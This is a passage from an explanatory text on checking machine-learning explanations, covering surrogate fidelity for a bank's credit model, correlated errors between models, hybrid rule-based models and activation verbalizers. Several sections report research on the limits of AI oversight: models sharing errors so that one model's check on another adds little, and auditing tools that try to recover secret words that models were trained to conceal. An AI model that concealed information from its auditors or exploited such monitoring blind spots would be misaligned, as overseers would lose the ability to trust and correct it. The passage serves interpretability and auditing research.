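The worst-group fidelity is 60%, but 30 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true figure could easily be below 50%. The bank should state that it hasn't tested the explainer on people with no credit history, since the overall figure of 83% doesn't apply to them.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that choosing the explainer with the highest worst-group fidelity may be better than equalising fidelity across groups, because equality can come from making explanations worse for everyone. Even worst-group fidelity would favour the balanced explainer in the second-card example, where its largest error is 6 points instead of 11.4. The developer should therefore also change important facts in the primary model and report whether the explainer gives the right direction for each group.

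The choice of groups matters too. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test combinations such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small. The people an explainer fits worst may also share a trait that isn't a protected characteristic, such as a short credit history. A developer can look for them by sorting the test cases by the explainer's error and checking what the worst ones have in common.

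Finally, the developer should report results on data that differs from the data used to fit the explainer, such as the following year's applications or those from a new region. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) distinguishes a change in the kinds of people who apply from a change in how their circumstances relate to the outcome. If more young people apply, the bank can measure the effect on fidelity immediately by running both models on their applications. But if a recession makes the same incomes less secure, both models will give the same outputs as before, so fidelity won't change. The bank won't learn that the primary model has become less accurate until borrowers start to miss payments.

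## Whether agreement between two models confirms a prediction

A surrogate can't show that a recession has made the bank's primary model less accurate, because it only imitates that model. A second model trained on who actually repaid can be a better check, but how much better depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### Why an imitator can't confirm what it imitates

Agreement supports a decision only if the two models agree more often when the primary model is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong),

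odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree, if primary is right) / P(agree, if primary is wrong)

Suppose the primary model decides correctly for 80% of applicants, so the odds that any one decision is correct are 4 to 1. If the surrogate agrees with 93% of the correct decisions and 93% of the wrong ones, the odds are still 4 to 1 when the two models agree.

A real surrogate may not match right and wrong decisions equally often. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the two models agreed on 930, and the primary model was right in about 800 cases. The share of agreed decisions that were right would be 86% if all 70 disagreements were over wrong decisions, and 78% if they were all over right ones. The higher figure is possible because a surrogate can be too simple to copy the primary model's odder mistakes. But the bank can't tell where the true figure falls in this range without knowing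 which applicants would have repaid.

A perfect explainer would repeat every mistake the primary model makes, so it could not also be a good checker, which would be right where the primary model is wrong. If the bank trains a separate model on repayment records, that model's agreement may support a refusal, but its reasons are not necessarily the primary model's. Thackshanaramana found that models trained on the same outcomes often reach the same answer from different inputs.

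### Two models that are each 90% accurate

Suppose the bank trains this separate model, and each model is right about 90% of applicants. Let q be the share of applicants about whom both are wrong. Both are then right about a share of 0.8 + q, and the proportion of agreed answers that are right is

(0.8 + q) / (0.8 + 2q)

If the errors are independent, q is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applicants as q rises.

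| | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| Wrong together in 8% of cases | 880 | 80 | 40 | 91.7% |
| Second model is a copy | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

If the second model is a copy of the first, its agreement gives the bank no new evidence. The models agree most often when their agreement provides the least evidence, so a high rate of agreement is no reassurance. To find q, the bank needs cases with known outcomes, which it has only for loans it granted.

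### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most recent measurements come from language models, where researchers can compare many models on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

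Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Their agreement still misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever makes that option tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which model that was.

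Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were right about 68% of the time on average. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and the unanimous answer was right on 90.9% of these, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Unanimity was real evidence, then, but much weaker than nine separate opinions would be. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

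n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. No number of similar models could take it above about 2.6.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings.

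Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. For human forecasters, however, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

Shared errors also affect people who seek a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants didn't make any shortlist, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every accurate model should reject. But someone refused by several lenders can't assume that each refusal is new evidence against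 them.

### Whether stronger models share more errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. The models in the middle row of the table agree on 96%, which is 14 points higher out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.14 / 0.18, or 0.78. Goel and colleagues' full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

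Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, sharing a developer added 6.6, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6.

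More recent models fit this pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.20. If two models were each 92% accurate and had an error correlation of 0.56, they would be right about 95% of the time when they agreed, compared with 99.2% if their errors were independent.

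Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for their weaker models, and the correlation barely changed. But wrong labels would matter more for strong models, which make few other errors.

### Possible causes of shared errors

Using a different company's model doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a weaker model can add more independent evidence than another strong one. But adding weaker models doesn't always improve the final answer. A majority vote of GPT, Claude and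 Grok was right 93.3% of the time, while a vote of 11 strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time.

A model built in a different way may also help. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that text-generating models shared classification errors with each other more often than with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that the researchers trained for the task. This suggests that training a model on the task, instead of relying on its general knowledge, leads to different errors. But Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a new architecture alone may not be enough. Nobody has yet established the main cause of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common method of fine-tuning makes errors more alike, and in their small experiment it made them slightly less alike.

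The models may not be unusually alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that even unrelated models will succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. When the researchers accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation in data like Kim's and Goel's disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model misses because of a shared blind spot counts as hard. In a test on income predictions, random forests seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other, but the correlation appeared once they added other kinds of model. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show which explanation is right.

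Suppose a bank uses two unrelated models that are always right about the same 80% of applicants and guess at random about the other 20%. Each is 90% accurate overall. They are wrong together in 5% of cases, so an agreed answer is right 94.4% of the time, well below the 98.8% expected if their errors were independent. Among the difficult applicants, an agreed answer is right only half the time, so agreement adds nothing for the people whose cases are most in doubt. The same is true if both models learned from data that left out people like these applicants.

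### Disagreement as a warning

When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If both are 90% accurate, a disagreement raises the chance that the primary model is wrong from 10% to 50%, however correlated their errors are. The correlation affects how many errors disagreement catches. In 1,000 cases, the primary model makes 100 errors. Disagreement catches 90 of them if the two models' errors are independent, 20 if both models are wrong in the same 8% of cases, and none if the second model is a copy of the first.

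*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes this asymmetry in software testing. Its researchers found a silently wrong code translation because a second model, which they had tried only to save money, produced a different output. Such a task can have more than one acceptable output, so a disagreement was a reason to check the translations but didn't prove that either was wrong.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement without asking the second model for its own answer. They run the first model's answer through the second model and record the probability p that it gives to each successive piece of text. The score is

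exp(−average of log p)

A high score means the second model assigned the answer a low probability. This can expose errors that the first model makes with confidence, which can't be detected from the first model's own uncertainty.

On exam-style questions, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, so some of this advantage may come from its greater knowledge. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems, having the second model work out its own answer was much better (0.90 against 0.62), though it takes more computing.

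The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while the AUC for the first model's own uncertainty was 0.85. A bank could use both signals, since a case may still need checking if the models agree but the first model is uncertain.

### Withholding the explanation

If the second model is a surrogate, a disagreement is mainly a reason to doubt the explanation. If the bank withheld the surrogate's reasons whenever the two outputs differed, 50 of the 300 refused applicants in the earlier example would get no explanation.

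In the made-up breakdown by credit history, the bank would withhold explanations from 14% of refused applicants with long histories and 40% of those with short ones. It would have to find the reasons for those refusals another way, such as by changing inputs to the primary model.

### Sending the case to a person

If the bank trained the second model on repayments, a disagreement is a reason to reconsider the decision itself. Suppose a loan officer reviews every disagreement and decides 70% of them correctly. If the models' errors are independent, the officer reviews 180 of 1,000 applications, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93.6%. If the models are wrong together in 8% of cases, the officer reviews only 40 applications and never sees the 80 that both models got wrong, so accuracy rises only to 90.8%.

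A system can also use confidence to choose which cases to send to a person. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small model made errors in 7.3% of 1,218 answers. Among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident, the error rate was 2.6%. The other 243 answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a reviewer would have a lot of difficult work.

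Sending doubtful cases to another model instead of a person may improve accuracy only slightly. Sending the least confident 10% to a larger model raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%. Sending half lowered it to 87.7%, because the larger model was less accurate overall.

### Letting an interpretable model decide some cases

A bank can avoid the question of whether agreement confirms a prediction by having only one model decide each case. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) puts a short set of rules in front of a black box. If an applicant satisfies a rule, the rule decides. Otherwise, the black box does. The algorithm chooses rules by balancing errors, the number of conditions people have to read, and the share of cases the rules decide. The paper calls this share *transparency*.

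Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, use linear models instead and allow more than two outcomes. Each outcome has its own linear model, which gives every case a score. The linear models decide a case only if

highest score − every other score ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold for the leading outcome. Otherwise, the black box decides. Raising the thresholds sends more cases to the black box.

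| Data | Cases the interpretable model decides | Accuracy of the combination | Accuracy of the black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, rules | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Juvenile delinquency, rules | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Childhood illness, linear models | 77.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% |

The census rules added about 60 errors in a test set of nearly 9,800 people. The gain on delinquency is only one or two more correct predictions in a test set of about 800 children, so it is safer to call that result a tie. Results were less favourable on the other datasets. Accuracy fell steadily on Wang and Lin's other two tabular datasets as the rules took over more decisions, and the linear models lost accuracy on the three other datasets that Rafique and colleagues tried.

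*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) improves on these designs with HybridCORELS, which builds on the algorithm behind Rudin's rule list. The paper reports that HybridCORELS equalled or beat earlier hybrids on almost all datasets. On two datasets, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy.

When a decision follows a rule, that rule is the actual reason for the decision, and people can object to it. One of the delinquency rules predicts that children will offend if someone has threatened and attacked them with a weapon and their friends have deliberately damaged property. People can see that this rule counts an attack against its victim, which many would think unfair.

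But in these examples a hybrid leaves 20% to 30% of people with a black-box decision, and their cases are likely to be the harder ones. The bank also can't check whether the two models agree unless it runs the black box on the cases that the rules decide.

The share of cases that the rules decide can also be misleading. Both census rules predict a low income, so the black box makes every high-income prediction. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a bank's rules could decide all 700 approvals, for a transparency of 70%, and still leave every refusal to the black box. The bank owes reasons to the applicants it refuses, so the relevant figure for them is the share of refusals that the rules decide.

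## Whether a language model describes the other model or its own knowledge

Simple rules can take over some of a credit model's decisions, but they can't replace a language model. Some researchers therefore try to explain language models with a *verbalizer*, a second language model that turns the first model's activations (the numbers inside its calculation) into text. Unlike a surrogate, a verbalizer receives these numbers, which probably differ between two models that refuse the same applicants for different reasons.

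However, a verbalizer also has a lot of its own knowledge. Suppose the primary model reads "The Eiffel Tower is tall". A researcher feeds the activations to a verbalizer, asks which country the text is about, and gets the answer "France". The primary model may have represented France internally, or the verbalizer may have recovered only the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activations and supplied the country itself. In the second case, the researcher learns only what the primary model was reading, which they already knew.

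In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide *privileged* information, which they define as information people can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### Two ways to feed activations to a verbalizer

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a way to read an activation without training anything. The researcher runs a text through the primary model and copies the activation of one token, usually the last. The researcher then gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and, partway through its computation, replaces one of its activations with the copied one. The verbalizer then completes the sentence.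 The two models normally have to be copies of each other, so that the same numbers mean the same thing in both. Otherwise, the researcher must first fit a conversion between them.

The other approach, *LatentQA*, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. For example, researchers instruct the primary model to talk like a pirate and save its activations during a conversation. The verbalizer then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. The correct answers come from the instruction, so nobody has to know in advance what the activations mean.

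Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks so that they could answer almost any question. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the oracles to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they received, which made up about 60% of a million training examples. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, and the researchers add the activation there as follows:

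h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the primary model's activation, and the double bars stand for length. The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, even though their lengths vary.

### A baseline that saw only the text

Li and colleagues used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each as both the primary model and the verbalizer. They used questions from earlier research on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

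| | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The averages don't show how results varied by task. With Llama, LatentQA did better than the baseline at identifying athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at identifying which country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When the researchers ran the same calculations one after another instead of in parallel, the Patchscopes average with Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

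The verbalizers must have used the activations, because they had no other access to the text. But a model that wasn't given the activations did at least as well on average, so a good score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information.

The team also found that a verbalizer can fail badly when it comes from a different family than the model it reads. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LatentQA's average fell from 0.64 to about 0.08. For a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, its answer was that the dish came from Japan.

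### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations. It reproduced the text almost word for word when given the activations of every token at one layer. When given only a single activation, it usually kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

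An ordinary copy of Llama answered the same questions from the rebuilt text. With text rebuilt from all the activations, it answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as LatentQA. With text rebuilt from one activation, it answered correctly about 31% of the time, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had an advantage because the researchers inserted the activation at each of Llama's 32 layers in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them.

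A verbalizer could therefore succeed by *text inversion*, which means recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge. The experiment shows this is possible, but not that verbalizers work this way.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the primary model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, then trained the primary model on these texts.

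The facts came in three versions. In one, they were typical of the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the last, they invented both the names and the facts, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. The primary model read only "My name is" and the name, and the verbalizer had to give the facts. The table shows how often each method gave the right country.

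| Facts the primary model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all six kinds of fact, LatentQA's average accuracy fell from 33% with typical facts to less than 4% with shuffled ones. When the primary model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the typical facts more often than the shuffled ones, so it was mostly guessing from the name. Patchscopes got 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the shuffled board games right, but the researchers attribute this to luck, since there are few common sports and board games and it had 32 attempts.

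They also reversed the test, using 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers to each question. LatentQA was right 24% of the time on average when both models had trained on the invented facts, and 27% when only the verbalizer had. In the reversed test, the primary model had never encountered these people, so a verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored close to zero. Guessing among ten answers would explain about 10 of those 27 percentage points, so much of the rest probably came from the verbalizer's own training.

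### What these results leave open

The verbalizer may have answered wrongly because the activations didn't contain the fact. The primary model was given only a name, and it may not retrieve someone's favourite food until a question requires it. Li and colleagues checked this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they trained directly on the activations. On the invented people, it averaged only 25%, about the same as LatentQA. The test with invented facts is also very hard, since the verbalizer has to produce words such as "Zephyrball" that it has never seen. That difficulty doesn't explain the low scores on shuffled facts, which used ordinary words.

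The experiments covered only fairly small models, and most involved answering factual questions. The researchers still consider verbalizers promising, but they conclude that the usual tests can't show which model's knowledge an answer comes from.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make it easier to tell where an answer comes from by splitting the job between two models. One writes out the text it recovers from an activation, and the other answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the recovered text already contained the error. With Llama's activations, this system scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA. But the researchers train the first model to reproduce the input, so a perfect version would only return text that people already have.

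### Secrets that are not in the text

Stronger evidence for verbalizers comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested the oracle on 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2. Other researchers had trained each copy to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, so it couldn't have learned the words from the copies during training, and recovering the prompt would not reveal them. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal states.

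The team also repeated the shuffled-facts test with 100 made-up people. Oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These scores are low compared with those of the open primary models, which answered over 80% of direct questions about the same facts, but they suggest the oracles found some information that was not in the text.

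*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner control. Its researchers trained three copies of each of four models, with each copy concealing a different word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". They ran the same text through all three copies and described the activations with a verbalizer, which had been trained to write descriptions from which activations can be rebuilt. At 12% to 25% of the positions where the text was identical, the description contained the copy's own secret word. Text inversion can't explain this, because the same text led to different descriptions.

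An oracle can still miss a trait already present in the model it was built from. In *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026) built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation about as well as an oracle built from a neutral model did, but it rarely detected its own. The researchers suggest that the fixation affects the activations in every training example but never the right answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. This seriously limits auditors, who may have no version of a model from before a fault appeared.

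Oracles also give wrong answers with high confidence. In an example from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026), an oracle reported 100% confidence in each of two answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of cases with an answer.

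Repeating the question won't remove an error that the oracle makes every time. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems. The oracle's predictions included "10" and "12" for every problem, even one whose answer was −8,369.

### Ordinary behaviour is harder to explain

A secret word stands out because nothing in the text accounts for it. Jakkli and colleagues tested a subtler difference. They gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a key fact, and found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning about both kinds. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification whether the problem was complete or incomplete, and it never identified the missing information. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations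 slightly towards the idea of pirates, the oracle detected a change before it was visible in the model's writing.

To explain a decision, a verbalizer has to find what caused it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mistakes and other unexpected behaviour that occurred naturally. In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The cause was the names of two of the code's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

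The researchers ran many such experiments, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Opus saw the conversation and, in some conditions, could also use an activation oracle or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

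The result is poor support for using current verbalizers to give the reasons for a decision, but it doesn't rule out better tools. The cause was always somewhere in the prompt, and Opus could often work it out by reading, so the tools had less to add than in the tests with secret words.

### Whether a model explains itself better

If an explainer's own knowledge is the problem, one solution is to use an explainer with the same knowledge as the primary model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a primary model to explain it and compared them with explainers made from other models. They determined the correct explanations by experimenting on the primary model.

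In one task, the researchers ran "Paris is the capital of" through the model but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. In another, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without it. The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right when the primary model was Qwen3-8B.

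| | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The copy was clearly better, but only after training. In the hint task, the explainer answered from the text of the question, so the copy's advantage probably came from having learned the same facts and habits as the original. An explainer's use of its own knowledge helps when both models have the same knowledge, although it misled people in the tests with fictional people.

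A third task suggests that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether the two are the same model. The explainers described what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of the model scored 76 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 scored 77, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. After the researchers fitted a conversion between the large model's activations and the small one's, the large model's score rose to 74, so much of its disadvantage had come from the mismatch between the two.

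Other evidence on self-explanation is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families of models that had given the same answer. But when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to predict how edits to a prompt would change each other's behaviour, each did as well as the other model did when trained to predict itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than other models' (this setting controls how random a model's outputs are). A bank couldn't assume that a model explains itself better than another model would without testing this on the kind of decision in question.

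### Controls for a convincing test

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and a verbalizer gives "missed payments" as the reason for a refusal. The application mentions missed payments, so the verbalizer may only be repeating the text. To check, the bank should run the verbalizer without activations, and then with activations from an unrelated application. It should also give an ordinary language model the text alone. If "missed payments" comes up just as often in all three tests, the explanation is no evidence about the primary model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of Jakkli's study, recommends that a test without activations become standard, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

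The bank should also keep the text the same and change the primary model's reason for refusing. It could train one copy of the model to refuse people for missed payments and another to refuse them for high card balances, then give each copy the same 100 applications that mention both problems. The table uses made-up figures to show how often two verbalizers might give "missed payments" as the reason.

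| | Copy that uses missed payments | Copy that uses card balances |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer A | 95 | 93 |
| Verbalizer B | 70 | 12 |

If the bank tested only the copy that uses missed payments, it would choose verbalizer A, which is right 95% of the time. But A gives nearly the same answer for both copies, so it is wrong about at least 93 of the 100 refusals by the copy that uses balances. B makes more mistakes on the copy that uses missed payments, but its answers depend on which copy it is reading.

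Missed payments are also easy to guess for anyone who knows about lending. The bank could train a copy to refuse people for something nobody would expect, such as owning a boat, and see whether the verbalizer reports it. It should then train the verbalizer, but not the primary model, on documents describing such a rule. If the verbalizer reports the rule, it is drawing on its own training. A linear probe would help to interpret a failure by showing whether the activations contained the information. Following Fornasiere and colleagues, the bank should also test the verbalizer on the model it was built from, where it is most likely to miss a fault.

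Even a verbalizer that passes all these tests may report something that the primary model represented but did not use. To check, the bank still has to delete the missed payments from the application and run the primary model again.

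## Whether a second model can check an explanation by reconstruction

The bank can run these controls because it planted the reasons itself. For most activations, nobody knows the right description, so there is nothing to compare a verbalizer's text with. Some researchers instead give the text to another model and measure how well that model can reconstruct the original activation from it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain a lot of information about the activation, but its statements may still be false.

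### Predicting a neuron's activity from its description

An early version of this idea dealt with single neurons, each of which computes one number for every token. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, describes how GPT-4 wrote a description of every one of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

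1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts and the neuron's activity, and ask it for a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. Give the description to another copy of GPT-4, which has to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of some other texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activity and the real activity.

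The correlation is the description's score. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In one layer that the researchers examined closely, the average score was 0.147.

The researchers also computed a stricter score by replacing the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measuring how much GPT-2's output changed. This tests whether the description captures how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Because it takes far more computing, they mostly relied on the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

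### Why a high score can hide a wrong description

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the words that fitted its description, and the description covered only 50% of the words on which the neuron was active. For example, a neuron with the description "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence. The descriptions weren't worthless, since descriptions paired with neurons at random failed completely. But among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a better description. (All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be weak.)

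Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten texts, five on which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. None of the first five will expose the error, because they all contain "2000". If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

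1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

About 95% of the time, then, nothing in the test could count against the description, even though half of the description is false. The bank has the same problem when missed payments and high card balances nearly always occur together in its test data. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that most evaluations of neuron descriptions check only the inputs that activate the neuron most, which can't reveal that a description is too broad.

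Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but set some neurons to the values they have when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons picked by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than neurons picked at random. Neurons picked because their activity tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so GPT-2 did contain neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. The researchers never found a task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests one neuron may be too small a unit to explain.

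### How a natural language autoencoder works

An activation contains thousands of numbers, which may mean more together than one at a time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed to explain whole activations. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it from the compressed form. In a *natural language autoencoder*, the compressed form is English text.

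The system consists of a verbalizer and a *reconstructor*, both made from copies of the primary model. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Run a text through the primary model and save the activation of one token at a chosen layer.
2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes several alternative explanations, each with four or five short passages.
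3. Give each explanation to the reconstructor, which sees neither the activation nor the original text and has to output the activation.
4. Measure the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and adjust the verbalizer so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of explanation that led to a small error.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

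FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all the activations. The bottom of the fraction is the error of a system that outputs the average regardless of the explanation. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.7. FVE is the same calculation as R², applied to lists of numbers.

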